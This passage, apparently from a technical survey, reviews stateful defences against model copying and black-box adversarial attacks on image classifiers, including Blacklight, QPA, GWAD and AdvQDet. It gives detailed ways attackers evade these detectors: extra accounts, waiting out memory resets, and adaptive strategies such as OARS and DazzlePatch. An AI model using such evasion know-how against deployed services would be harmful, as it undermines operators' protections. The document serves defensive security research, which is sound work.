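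An attacker can also use a copy of the model as a surrogate for transfer attacks. Two defences against copying monitor individual accounts, and their papers discuss what happens when the attacker has several.

*D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people who copy an image classifier usually lack pictures like those in its training data. The defence stores the vectors of each account's latest 16 or 32 queries. For each class the model has predicted, it compares the average and spread of these vectors with those of the training pictures. If the difference is too large, the account gets a random label.

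On CIFAR-10, a copy trained on 50,000 of the model's answers reached 87.1% accuracy without the defence and 12.4% with it, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The defended model's own accuracy stayed at 94.27%, and the largest loss on the five datasets was 0.37 percentage points. But those tests used pictures from the model's own datasets. When honest customers' pictures came from a different collection, a detector set to wrongly flag 5% of honest queries missed 5.7% of copying queries.

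Mei and colleagues argue that evading D-ADD would take thousands of accounts, because copying a model takes 6 to 20 million queries and the defence needs only a few to judge an account. They did not test this, and their own attack on CIFAR-10 used far fewer queries. If each account provided 16 correct answers before the defence reacted, an attacker would need 3,125 accounts to get 50,000 answers. Verifying that many accounts by phone would cost between $250 and about $3,200, which a competitor might well pay for a copy of a commercial model.

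Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2026), in *ADAGE*, protect models that work on networks of connected items, such as research papers linked by shared authors. Their defence divides the training network into communities, which are groups of closely connected items, and records what share τ of them each account has asked about. When the model returns labels, the chance that the defence swaps the answer for a random one is

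1 / (1 + e^(10 × (1 − 2τ)))

The defence swaps about one in 400 answers for a customer who has covered 20% of the communities, half at 50% coverage, and almost all at 90%. In one test, it reduced the accuracy of a stolen copy from 88.5% to 36.9%. Customers who stayed within one community got 87% to 89% accuracy, compared with 90% from the undefended model.

By the same formula, an attacker who could tell the communities apart could weaken the defence by dividing them among five accounts, which would keep each account at 20%, where nearly every answer is correct. For models that return vectors instead of labels, Xu and colleagues propose transforming the vectors differently for each account, so that answers from different accounts don't fit together. They tested an attacker who sent the same queries from two accounts to work out how to convert one account's vectors into the other's. For one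 model, finding a good conversion took more than 80% of the available queries, while copying the model took at most 25%. They report that a further test with more accounts also favoured the defence.

This trick doesn't work for image classifiers that return labels, because "dog" has to mean the same thing to every customer. For models that return labels or probabilities, Xu and colleagues suggest making queries more expensive as they reveal more about the model.

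Chen and colleagues' detector targets query-based attacks and reacts to queries that are too similar, while ADAGE targets copying and reacts to queries that are too varied. Each affects a different group of honest customers, so an operator who runs both defenses to stop both threats would put more of those customers at risk.

### Making extra accounts harder to get

Xu and colleagues name two general remedies for sybil accounts: having a trusted third party confirm that each account belongs to a different person, and making accounts or queries expensive. They tested neither, but the figures above show roughly how much each could achieve.

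Charging per query hardly affects an attacker who needs fewer than a thousand queries. The same is true of proof of work, which makes the user's computer solve a puzzle before it gets an answer. If each puzzle used one cent of computing time, an attack of 861 queries would cost an extra $8.61, while an honest business making 10,000 queries a day would pay an extra $100 daily.

The operator could instead charge a deposit for each account, which customers lose if they are banned. With a $20 deposit, 18 accounts would cost the attacker $360, but an attacker using the Square attack would risk at most $40. At 1,000 false alarms a day, the operator would also take $20,000 a day from honest customers unless it checked each case before keeping the money.

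If a service requires a different payment card for each account, one person can still open several accounts by using several cards, including prepaid and virtual ones. The requirement also shuts out people who have no card or don't want their use of the service tied to their name.

A phone check alone adds between a few cents and about a dollar to the cost of each account, based on market prices for verifications. Prices vary by country, so an operator could refuse numbers from the cheapest countries. That would raise the attacker's costs, but it would also exclude every honest customer there, and the attacker could still buy numbers from elsewhere.

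Checking a passport or driving licence, perhaps with a photograph of the customer's face, should make an account much harder to get than a text-message code does, because an attacker would need other people's documents or their cooperation. But the operator or its contractor then holds sensitive records that someone could steal, customers can no longer use the service anonymously, and people without suitable documents can't use it at all. These are serious drawbacks for an image-recognition service, especially since an attacker who needs three accounts may only need help from two friends.

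A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer. The issuer might be a government office or another body that checks people once. With suitable cryptography, the holder can prove this to a service without giving a name. The service receives a code that stays the same each time that person uses it, but the person has a different code at every other service. The service can therefore refuse a second account without learning who the customer is, and two services can't match their records by comparing codes.

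This would protect privacy better than collecting documents, but issuers would have to stop one person from getting several credentials. If a service accepts credentials from five issuers that don't check for duplicates with one another, one person can open five accounts, which is more than the SurFree attack needs. People can also sell or lend their credentials, and anyone whom no issuer will certify loses access. Before relying on this method, an operator would need to know what a borrowed credential costs, much as the Cambridge index now lists prices for borrowed phone numbers.

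Stronger identity checks also make false alarms more harmful. If each person can have only one account, an honest customer who loses it by mistake cannot open another and is shut out permanently. An operator that ties accounts to people therefore needs a lower false positive rate or a quick way to appeal, and should suspend accounts at the first alarm instead of closing them.

The operator can also link accounts that probably belong to the same person because they share a payment card, device, internet address or pattern of activity. It can then run the detector on their combined histories. If it correctly linked all 18 accounts in the NES attack, the attacker would again have about 50 queries in total, not 50 per account.

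Wrongly linking accounts can harm honest people. Everyone at a university may appear to use the same internet address, and students on the same course may upload pictures of the same specimen. If the detector treats them as one customer, their similar pictures look like an attack, and a ban could affect the whole group. Linking also requires the operator to collect and keep information about devices and behaviour that it may not otherwise need.

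This remedy should work better against copying than against adversarial examples. Someone running 3,125 accounts will find it hard to keep them from sharing addresses, cards or habits, but someone with two or three can use separate devices and connections, which leaves the operator very little to link them by. The operator could also link accounts by the similarity of their queries, which means comparing queries across all accounts.

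### Where one account per person is a fair assumption

Some organisations already know who their users are. A hospital issues logins to its staff, and a bank checks customers' identities before opening their accounts. A company that sells a model only to businesses under contract knows which firm is responsible for each account. Extra accounts are hard to get in these cases, and the checks add no new burden because they already exist for other reasons. A per-account detector also keeps each account's history separate, which may matter to a hospital or a bank.

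The assumption can still fail if an attacker steals a colleague's password or works with someone else. It is weakest for services that let anyone sign up online with an email address or phone number, which are also the services that most need protection from strangers. Operators of these services should expect the per-account detector to slow down careless attackers, but not to stop someone willing to spend a few dollars.

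Even where each person has only one account, a detector alone can't stop attacks that finish within 50 queries, so the operator also needs a stateless defense, such as label-only answers or adversarial training. Before deployment, the operator should run current attacks on its own model and count how many succeed within 50 queries. If many do, identity checks will inconvenience customers without stopping these attacks.

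## Comparing every query with all earlier queries, whoever sent them

Li and colleagues' detector, Blacklight, keeps one record of past queries for the whole service and compares every new query with everything in it, instead of monitoring accounts separately.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) points out that detectors which store past queries differ mainly in how they summarise each one. Chen and colleagues used a neural network, while Blacklight uses hashes, which are very quick to look up.

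Li and colleagues published the final version in August 2022 at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. It covers eight attacks, up from five in the 2020 version, and some results differ, so it helps to know which version a quoted figure comes from.

### From a picture to 50 hashes

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255. Blacklight handles it in five steps:

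1. It adds a secret random number to each value, starting again from 0 on reaching 255, and rounds the result down to a multiple of 50. With a secret number of 47, a value of 120 becomes 167 and rounds to 150. So does every other value from 103 to 152.
2. It puts the rounded values in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it, one place at a time. This gives 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 windows.
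3. It combines each window with a second secret and applies SHA-3, a standard hash function, which turns the window into a number that looks random. Identical windows always give the same number, but a difference in one rounded value gives a completely different one.
4. It sorts the 3,053 hashes by size and keeps the top 50. These are the picture's fingerprint, which goes into the store.
5. It counts how many of the 50 hashes each earlier fingerprint contains. If any contains more than 25, Blacklight rejects the query. Otherwise the model receives the original picture, without the rounding.

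Blacklight keeps the top 50 hashes from each query, so two copies of the same picture give the same 50. If it picked 50 at random for each query, the two copies would share fewer than one hash on average (50 × 50 / 3,053 = 0.8). An attacker without the two secrets can't work out which windows the top 50 hashes come from, and so has to change windows all over the picture to be sure of changing the fingerprint.

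### How the threshold follows

Suppose two pictures differ in D of their 3,053 hashes. Hashes look random, so every window is equally likely to reach the top 50, and the pictures should share about

50 × (1 − D / 3,053)

hashes. The true average is slightly lower, because a shared hash counts only if it reaches the top 50 in both pictures. Li and colleagues prove that a calculation of this kind gives an upper limit on the chance of a match, and their measurements on CIFAR-10 came close to it. The table applies their formula to the normal threshold of 25 and a lower one of 15.

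| Hashes that differ | Average number shared | Chance of sharing more than 25 | Chance of sharing more than 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 40% | 30 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | 44% | over 99% |
| 60% | 20 | 6% | 90% |
| 90% | 5 | practically 0 | under 0.002% |

The threshold has to be higher than the number of hashes that ordinary pictures share, and lower than the number that successive attack queries share. An operator can use the model's training pictures to measure how many hashes ordinary pictures share. With a threshold of 25, Li and colleagues found false positive rates below 0.1% on all four test collections. Lowering it to 15 raised the rate on CIFAR-10 to 0.74%.

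Two pictures must be very similar to share more than half of their hashes, because each colour value belongs to up to 20 windows. If every value in a picture changes by one level out of 255, about 2.4% of the values cross a rounding boundary. A window stays the same only if none of its 20 values crosses, which happens 62% of the time, so the two pictures share about 31 hashes and match. If every value changes by four levels, the pictures share only about 7 hashes, too few to match, although a person would see no difference.

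Blacklight therefore depends on the attacker taking very small steps, as ordinary attacks do. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were on average 20 to 380 times closer to each other than two unrelated pictures were. A new query also needs to match only one earlier query to be flagged.

### Why it rejects queries instead of closing accounts

Li and colleagues considered closing the account behind a suspicious query, but this harms honest customers more than attackers with spare accounts. They also considered returning misleading answers, but this would need more computation and record-keeping, and the operator would have to make sure the attacker never received a correct answer.

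They chose to reject the query and leave the account alone. This works only if the detector catches nearly all of an attack's queries. In one of their examples, an attack needed 322 answers to succeed. Chen and colleagues' detector stopped six queries, but the attacker switched accounts each time and still collected all 322 answers.

When the defence checks queries against a memory shared by all accounts, it rejects a near-copy of an earlier query whichever account sends it, so 18,000 accounts are no more useful to an attacker than one. The operator doesn't need to ask for passports, deposits or phone numbers, and customers can remain anonymous.

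The shared memory does weaken privacy in another way, because a rejection reveals that someone has recently sent a very similar picture. A person with a copy of a confidential picture could send it to find out whether anyone else had submitted it.

### Results against eight attacks

Li and colleagues ran the eight attacks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, MNIST and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Each attack started from 1,000 pictures (500 for ImageNet), aimed for a particular wrong label, and stopped after 100,000 queries. The perturbation budget was 0.05 (about 13/255) in most tests. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results.

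| Attack | Attacker sees | Success without Blacklight | Queries until detection | Share of queries caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 100% | 2 | 98.3% |
| ECO | Scores | 89% | 2 | 99.4% |
| NES, label-only version | Label only | 89% | 2 | 98.7% |
| HopSkipJump | Label only | 100% | 7 | 97.1% |
| QEBA | Label only | 99% | 6 | 96.9% |
| Policy-Driven | Label only | 100% | 7 | 97.3% |
| SurFree | Label only | 100% | 8 | 96.8% |
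| Boundary | Label only | 95% | 25 | 64.4% |

When Blacklight rejected the queries it detected, no attack succeeded on any of the four datasets. This is strong evidence that Blacklight works on CIFAR-10, where every attack usually succeeded without it. The evidence is weaker for some other combinations of attack and dataset. For example, the label-only version of NES succeeded only 1% of the time on MNIST without Blacklight, so the fall to 0% is little evidence that the defence works there.

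The Boundary attack takes larger steps at first, so Blacklight detected it late and caught fewer of its queries. Li and colleagues let the attack run for a million queries, and it never succeeded. The queries Blacklight missed were probably the early, widely spaced ones, not the closely spaced ones the attack needs to finish.

They ran the same CIFAR-10 attacks against two detectors that monitor accounts separately. Chen and colleagues' detector raised its first alarm after 52 to 54 queries and flagged at most 2.1% of each attack's queries. PRADA, which was designed to stop people from copying models, raised its first alarm after 111 to 115 queries and flagged less than 1%. Attackers who switched accounts succeeded as often as with no defence.

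A version for text also worked well in a small test. It replaces each word with a list of numbers, then rounds and hashes those numbers as the image version does with colour values. On film reviews, it caught at least 99.7% of the queries from three attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.49%.

Li and colleagues suggest adding adversarial training to defend against transfer attacks, although it reduces accuracy on clean inputs. One transfer attack had a 0% success rate against the combined defense on CIFAR-10.

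### A less favourable repeat of the tests

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, ran Blacklight again with its published code and the same threshold, while developing a detector of their own. For four of their six attacks (NES, Square, HopSkipJump and QEBA), it caught 94% to 99% of queries on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, close to the original results. For the other two, it caught far fewer:

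| Attack | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, repeat | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 64.4% | 21% | 95.1% | 3% |
| SurFree | 96.8% | 7% | 97.6% | 5% |

None of these attacks tried to avoid detection. A likely reason for the difference is that both attacks accepted any wrong label in the repeat, which takes less searching than finding the particular wrong label the original versions needed. SurFree averaged 167 queries on CIFAR-10 in the repeat and 1,396 in the original test.

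An attack that gets 93% of its answers will probably succeed without the rest. For many services, any wrong label is enough to do harm. A spammer, for example, only needs the filter to miss the message. Operators of such services should therefore give more weight to the repeat than to the original figures, even though the repeat's authors had a competing detector to promote.

### Time and storage

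Comparing pictures directly is the obvious way to find near-copies, but it is slow. Li and colleagues found that comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others took 23 minutes on a six-core server. At that speed, one server would need about 44 years to check a million queries.

Blacklight avoids this by keeping a table that lists, for each stored hash, the queries whose fingerprints contain it. For a new query, it needs only to look up 50 hashes and find the earlier query that turns up most often. With a million stored CIFAR-10 queries, the whole process took 4 to 8 milliseconds on a desktop processor, compared with 50 milliseconds for the model itself. The time did not rise noticeably as the store grew to that size.

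The two detectors built for separate accounts slow down in proportion to the number of stored queries. When Li and colleagues put a million CIFAR-10 queries into one shared history, Chen and colleagues' detector took 12 seconds per query and PRADA took 3.4 seconds. An operator therefore can't fix them simply by treating all customers as one account.

Blacklight spends nearly all its time computing hashes, so it is slower for larger pictures. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which produce 150,479 hashes with the window of 50 that Li and colleagues used. They report that a graphics processor made the calculation 20 times faster, at 20 milliseconds, which implies about 400 milliseconds without one. Moving the window 25 places at a time would reduce the number of hashes to about 6,000, and in their tests the step size had little effect on detection or false alarms.

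Each fingerprint takes 1.6 kilobytes, and a million take about 2 gigabytes with the table. Li and colleagues mention a target for scale of 300 million images, the number that Facebook's moderation systems process in a day. Storing a day's fingerprints would then take about 600 gigabytes, which a company of Facebook's size can afford.

Speed at that scale is less certain. The tests stopped at a million stored queries, and Li and colleagues left designing an efficient matching algorithm to later work. Matching takes longer for a hash that many pictures share, such as one from a plain background, because the table lists many queries under it.

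### False alarms can grow with the memory

Every stored query is another chance for an honest one to match by accident. Suppose any two ordinary queries match with probability p, independently of all other pairs. With n stored queries, the share of honest queries that Blacklight rejects is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2 in a billion, for example, the rate looks negligible for a small service but is intolerable for a large one, as the middle column below shows.

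As a published check, Li and colleagues sent a million random ImageNet pictures to Blacklight without clearing its memory, and it rejected 0.37% of them. The memory started empty and grew to about a million pictures, so each new picture was compared with about 500,000 stored ones on average. Assuming independence as before, this gives a p of about 7.4 in a billion, which is used in the last column.

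| Stored queries | Honest queries rejected if p is 2 in a billion | Honest queries rejected if p is 7.4 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 10 million | 2% | 7% |
| 100 million | 18% | 52% |

Neither column is a forecast, because matches between honest users' queries are not independent. Many come from pictures that are alike, such as two frames of one video. Those frames match no matter how many unrelated pictures are stored, so false alarms of this kind need not become more common as the memory grows. Matches between unrelated pictures do become more common, and the single rate for the million pictures doesn't separate the two kinds.

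A low false positive rate with a million stored queries is not enough to justify using Blacklight with 300 million, because the rate may grow as more queries are stored. An operator can check by replaying a sample of real traffic against memories of several sizes. If the rate grows, raising the threshold will lower it, but Blacklight will then miss more attack queries.

### Honest traffic that looks like an attack

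To test Blacklight on pictures of similar things, Li and colleagues downloaded 80,000 photographs from Flickr for each of 20 search words. Blacklight rejected 0.37% of them on average, from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". It also rejected 1.74% of about 554,000 frames from YouTube videos of celebrities. A common hashing method designed to recognise altered copies of a picture did much worse, rejecting more than 10% of the Flickr photographs and 67% of the video frames.

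These tests left out exact copies, which share all 50 hashes and would always cause a rejection. Exact copies made up about 1.3% of the Flickr photographs and 5.7% of the video frames. Counting them as false alarms would raise the two rates to about 1.7% and 7.3%. Honest customers do send exact copies, for instance when their software retries after a failed connection or when two people upload the same popular picture.

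An operator could handle exact copies separately by returning the earlier answer, which gives an attacker no new information if the model always gives the same answer to the same picture. Without this exception, a customer can't get past a false alarm by resubmitting the picture, because it now also matches their own earlier query.

Fixed cameras are a harder case because their frames are not exact copies. Lee and colleagues mixed 5,000 ordinary pictures with 2,000 camera stills and added queries from one of five attacks. Blacklight's false positive rate averaged 31% with CIFAR-10 pictures and 42% with ImageNet pictures. The stills caused most of the false positives.

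Their definition of this rate is unclear. For this test they define both the false positive rate and the detection rate as shares of the flagged queries, but the two rates don't add up to 100%, as they would under that definition. If the 31% is a share of honest queries, as they define it elsewhere, Blacklight rejected about 2,200 of the 7,000, slightly more than the number of stills. In that case, a security company could lose almost its entire service.

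When Lee and colleagues adjusted Blacklight's settings, the false alarms disappeared, but the share of attack queries it caught fell from 97% to 67% on CIFAR-10 and from 91% to 54% on ImageNet. The operator could instead exempt known cameras from comparison with their own earlier frames, but anyone who controlled an exempt account could then attack from it without interference.

Plain backgrounds may cause similar trouble. Li and colleagues used a longer window for MNIST because its digits have a large black background. Product photographs in online shops often have a pure white background, and if the same half of two pictures is white, about half of their hashes match. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, Blacklight's false positive rate on MNIST was 13% in one run and at most 0.08% in the other five, so an operator shouldn't rely on a single test.

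### The daily reset and the patient attacker

Feng and colleagues describe Blacklight as clearing its whole memory about once a day, and Li and colleagues also replace the secret used in the hashes each time. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who stops at every rejection and continues after the next reset, with 100 runs of each of five attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Average queries | Average resets |
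|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,121 | 1,092 |
| Boundary | 6,160 | 2,285 |
| NES, with scores | 12,695 | 11,471 |
| ECO | 16,591 | 16,590 |
| NES, label-only version | 67,099 | 65,837 |

With one reset a day, the fastest attack takes 1,092 days, or about three years, and the slowest takes 180 years. Li and colleagues conclude that waiting is impractical. But *Query Provenance Analysis*, which presents a newer detector that also clears its memory every 24 hours, acknowledges that long-running attacks may escape.

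The three-year figure depends on the attack needing more than a thousand queries and getting only about one answer a day. SurFree needed 167 queries in the repeat by Li, Zhang and colleagues, and Blacklight caught 7% of them, or about 12. If the attacker waited for a reset after each rejection, the attack would take less than two weeks.

It also depends on how much the operator can store. A service that fills its memory every hour has to reset it 24 times a day, which would shorten the three years to about six and a half weeks. Keeping fingerprints for longer slows the attacker down, but with more of them stored, the service may reject more honest queries. In the first illustration above, a service with ten million queries a day would reach a false positive rate of 2% after one day and 18% after ten days without a reset.

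Waiting also limits the attacker less than it seems, because attacks on unrelated pictures don't interfere with each other. Someone who started a new HopSkipJump attack every day would get no adversarial examples for three years, then about one a day.

Another weakness of a complete reset is that the first queries afterwards have nothing to match. The operator could instead delete each fingerprint after 24 hours, so that every query is compared with a full day of earlier traffic. Blacklight would then have to keep the same secrets for longer, or compute two fingerprints per query while old and new secrets overlapped.

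All the estimates for a patient attacker assume that the attacker sends the same queries as in an ordinary attack. An attacker who makes the queries look less alike, as in the adaptive tests in the next section, may not have to wait.

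## Missed attacks against false alarms: how far query comparison holds up

Blacklight flags a query when its fingerprint is close enough to that of an earlier query, so an attacker can avoid detection by making successive queries less alike. But the attacker learns less from larger changes about how the model behaves near the original picture. The detector works if any change large enough to avoid detection is too large to be useful to the attacker. The operator can make detection harder to avoid by flagging looser matches, but this causes more false alarms.

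### A simple model of detection

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. They started with a deliberately simple detector that divides the range of each colour value into equal-width bins and flags a query only if every value falls into the same bin as in some earlier query. The attacker sends a picture and then a copy with random noise added to every value.

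Suppose every value of the original lies in the middle of its bin, which is the best case for the defender. Let b be the standard deviation of the noise, measured in bin widths. A value stays in its bin if its noise is between −0.5 and 0.5, which has probability 2Φ(0.5/b) − 1. Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal random number is below z. The detector catches the copy only if all d values stay in their bins, so

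chance of escape = 1 − (2Φ(0.5/b) − 1)^d

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, which makes the result very sensitive to the noise:

| Noise b, in bin widths | Chance that a given value leaves its bin | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 in 1.7 million | 99.8% |
| 0.12 | 1 in 32,000 | 91% |
| 0.14 | 1 in 2,800 | 34% |
| 0.15 | 1 in 1,200 | 7% |

Blacklight uses bins 50 levels wide, so the first row corresponds to noise of 5 levels and the last to 7.5. Real colour values are spread across their bins, so an attacker can evade detection with less noise. Changing every value by four levels is enough to get past Blacklight, as the previous section showed.

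The operator can respond with wider bins. Doubling the width lowers b from 0.15 to 0.075, and the detector catches practically every copy. But two different pictures are also more likely to fall into the same bins, which causes a false positive.

Hooda and colleagues turn this into an upper limit on the detection rate for a given false positive rate. The formula they print is much too loose, because its last step uses the chance that every value leaves its bin, when a single one is enough. With 3,072 values that chance is practically zero, so the printed limit is about 100% and rules nothing out. Using the escape formula above instead gives

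detection rate ≤ 1 − (1 − false positive rate) × chance of escape

With a b of 0.15, the limit is 7.2% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 8.1% at a rate of 1%.

They also prove a limit for more general detectors, which turn each picture into a list of features and flag a query whose features are close to earlier ones. Suppose the distance between two pictures' features is always between K₁ and K₂ times the distance between the pictures, and let M be the average distance between two natural pictures. The detection rate can't exceed the chance that the total length of the noise is below

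(K₂ / K₁) × M / (1 − false positive rate)

K₂ is at least as large as K₁, so this quantity is never smaller than M. The limit therefore has almost no effect until the noise is longer than the distance between two unrelated pictures. If unrelated pictures typically differ by 60 levels in each value, the attacker would have to add more than 60 levels of noise for the limit to matter, which would obscure the picture. Attacks on these detectors use noise of only a few levels, so the limit has almost no effect on them.

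Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA, a similar detector whose hashes are meant to stay the same when a picture changes slightly. They measured false positives mostly on a million random pictures, and detection on 100 pictures with added noise. At every noise level, catching more attack queries meant flagging more legitimate ones. More noise made this trade-off worse, and on ImageNet both detectors did badly once the noise's standard deviation exceeded 0.01, or two to three levels on the 0–255 pixel scale.

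More noise also hurt the attacker. When Hooda and colleagues estimated the gradient with larger noise and moved a picture in that direction, the model's error grew less. (Their theorem for this effect can't be right as printed, because it also implies a good estimate for noise close to zero, where the estimate it describes shrinks to zero.) The measurements show that more noise hurts both the attacker and the defender, but not which of them fails first.

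### What a rejection tells the attacker

Feng and colleagues tested Blacklight against an adaptive strategy called OARS, which they added to six existing attacks. They ran each attack on 100 pictures, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and at most 100,000 queries. The table gives the success rate and the average number of queries in successful attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Queries | ImageNet | Queries |
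|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA | 98% | 1,294 | 50% | 37,924 |
| SurFree | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

Without the adaptive strategy, all six attacks had a success rate of 0% on both datasets. That baseline is slightly unfair to the attacker, because these attacks gave up at the first rejection. Still, a repeat with 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures gave adaptive success rates of 83% to 99%. In *AdvQDet*, a second team (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ran the adaptive attacks against Blacklight while developing its own detector, and measured success rates of 92% to 100% on CIFAR-10 and 37% to 93% on ImageNet.

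Rejected queries give an attacker information, although Blacklight was designed on the assumption that they don't. Each response shows whether the query was too close to an earlier one, so after enough responses the attacker can work out roughly how different the queries need to be. Some attacks succeeded simply by replacing each rejected query. SurFree succeeded this way on 79% of CIFAR-10 pictures, after 48 queries on average.

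This also undermines Li and colleagues' estimate that a patient attacker would need at least three years of daily resets, because an attacker whose queries the detector accepts doesn't have to wait for a reset.

The strategy adds little to the cost of an attack. NES needed about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 model and about 1,500 with Blacklight in place. At $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, the difference is less than a dollar. The largest increase was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet. An attacker may also use about 1,000 queries to choose settings, once per dataset.

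Feng and colleagues then tried to repair the detector:

- **Flagging looser matches.** They raised Blacklight's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, so that sharing 15 of the 50 hashes was enough for a match. On about a million pictures, the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. A service with a million queries a day would have about 9,000 false alarms instead of 2,000.
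- **Changing the fingerprint.** With other bin and window sizes at the same false positive rate, every attack still succeeded at least 80% of the time. Two well-known picture hashes, PHash and Facebook's PDQ, did no better, with NES succeeding 99% and 96% of the time.
- **Running two detectors together.** Blacklight and PIHA combined still let through 63% to 95% of attacks, depending on the method. The combination also has more false positives than either detector alone.

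A defence could hide rejections by returning random labels, but an attacker could probably recognise these by their statistics. Random labels would also give wrong answers for unaltered pictures rejected by mistake.

Hiding rejections might not be enough. Lee and colleagues found a way to alter pictures slightly so that Blacklight's fingerprints no longer matched, without first learning much from its rejections. Blacklight compares only a small sample of each picture's hashes, so the samples from two similar pictures can share almost no hashes.

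### Three designs that followed

#### Judging groups of queries

Query provenance analysis (QPA), developed by Li, Zhang and colleagues, looks for attacks in groups of queries. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity is above a low threshold. Over time, an attack's queries form a large connected group, even if no two are similar enough for Blacklight to flag.

QPA scores each group by adding up the similarities along its links. An attacker who keeps every similarity down to 0.3 and sends 100 queries creates 99 links and gets a score of 29.7. An honest customer who sends two near-copies with a similarity of 0.9 gets a score of 0.9. Averaging the similarities would give the customer the higher score. A statistical test then picks out groups with unusually high scores, and a small neural network checks whether their shape resembles that of an attack.

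The second check matters because some honest groups also have high scores. A fixed camera that sent 100 frames with similarities of 0.9 would score 89.1, three times the attacker's score. The network would have to classify the camera's group as harmless, but its training examples of honest traffic were randomly selected pictures.

Li, Zhang and colleagues report that attacks using OARS succeeded 4.08% of the time against QPA, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. QPA's false positive rate was 0.04%. On ImageNet, it detected 99% of ordinary SurFree queries, while Blacklight detected 5%.

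The drawback is that a group needs enough queries before its shape is informative. In most tests, QPA needed about 18 to 20 queries to detect an attack, while Blacklight often needed two. Waiting for 18 to 20 queries is too late for some attacks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Square needed only 17 queries on average to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 model.

#### Watching how queries change

GWAD analyzes the change from each query to the next rather than the images. As Ali and colleagues describe it, the detector measures how closely the direction of each change matches that of the one before. It collects these measurements in a histogram. A classifier trained on known attacks then determines whether the histogram resembles one of them. The designers found that a history of 256 queries worked best.

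This design should catch an attacker who spaces queries out but still moves in a regular pattern. But on a shared service, most neighbouring queries come from different customers, which would break up the pattern. If the operator instead kept a separate history for each account, an attacker could switch accounts before the histogram filled.

#### Recognising altered copies

AdvQDet improves the comparison itself. Wang and colleagues started with the image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder turns each picture into a list of 512 numbers. They trained it further to produce similar lists for altered versions of the same picture, including versions that a white-box attack had altered to make the lists differ.

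For two versions i and j of one picture, the training minimises

−log( e^(s(i,j)/τ) / Σₖ e^(s(i,k)/τ) )

Here s is the similarity between two lists (1 means they point in the same direction), the sum runs over j and the other pictures in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the training separates the pictures. Suppose τ is 0.1 and ten other pictures each have a similarity of 0.5 to version i. If j has a similarity of 0.9 to i, the loss is 0.17. If an attacker's changes lower that similarity to 0.6, the loss rises to 1.54, and training makes the two versions' lists more similar again.

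The finished AdvQDet detector compares each query with all earlier ones from every account. If the similarity to an earlier query exceeds a threshold of 0.90 or 0.95, depending on the dataset, it returns the stored answer to that query. This is meant to avoid giving the attacker new information. But two different pictures seldom get exactly the same scores, so a repeated answer can reveal that the detector has found a match.

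Wang and colleagues report a 0% success rate against AdvQDet for seven ordinary attacks on five datasets and for six attacks with OARS on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. AdvQDet detected the ordinary attacks after 2.66 queries on average. OARS fails because it has to learn from accepted queries, and AdvQDet accepts almost none.

Storing the lists for 100 million queries takes 191 GB, or 95 GB at lower precision. Search time may be a bigger obstacle. Comparing one query with a million stored ones took 2.63 milliseconds on a graphics processor at the lower precision. If the time grows in proportion, 100 million would take about a quarter of a second. Wang and colleagues suggest faster approximate searches but did not measure them, and any approximate search might miss some matches, which an attacker could learn to exploit.

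### Tests of the new detectors

Ali and colleagues tested all three detectors with attacks that had access to the model's scores. They write that each detector's designers claimed OARS had a 0% success rate against it, although the QPA paper gives 4.08%. The table compares the designers' figures for adaptive attacks with the best later result at a perturbation budget of 0.05.

| Detector | Designers' figure | Later result | Pictures in the later test |
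|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 0% | 81% to 99% | 100 per attack, CIFAR-10 |
| QPA | 4.08% | 59.5%, or 67.5% after four restarts | 200, ImageNet |
| GWAD | 0% | over 99% | 1,000, CIFAR-10 |
| AdvQDet | 0% | 21.0%, or 39.0% after nine restarts | 200, ImageNet |

GWAD failed against the ordinary, unadapted Square attack. It flagged only 0.7% of the queries, even though its history was full before the attack began. At a budget of 0.01, Square still succeeded on 63.8% of the pictures, nearly all of them within the limit that GWAD's designers had used. The classifier had learned to identify certain attacks, and evidently failed to identify this version of Square.

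QPA's result depends on how the attack measures distance. Square succeeded on 1% of pictures with ℓ2, which the designers had used in most of their tests, but on 32.5% with ℓ∞. QPA flagged about 98% of the ℓ∞ queries, but the few answers it allowed were enough for the attack to work. A version of Square that changed more of the picture at once reached the 59.5% in the table.

AdvQDet was the hardest to beat, and Ali and colleagues designed a new attack for it called DazzlePatch. AdvQDet relies on an attacker's queries looking alike as whole pictures. DazzlePatch keeps part of the picture constant and varies the rest, then restores the original content so that the final example stays within the budget. AdvQDet caught 41% of DazzlePatch's queries on the first run, compared with 99.7% of Square's.

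In the next table, successes are cumulative across runs, and the budget rises after the ninth and fifteenth restarts. The last column shows the effect of adding random cropping to AdvQDet.

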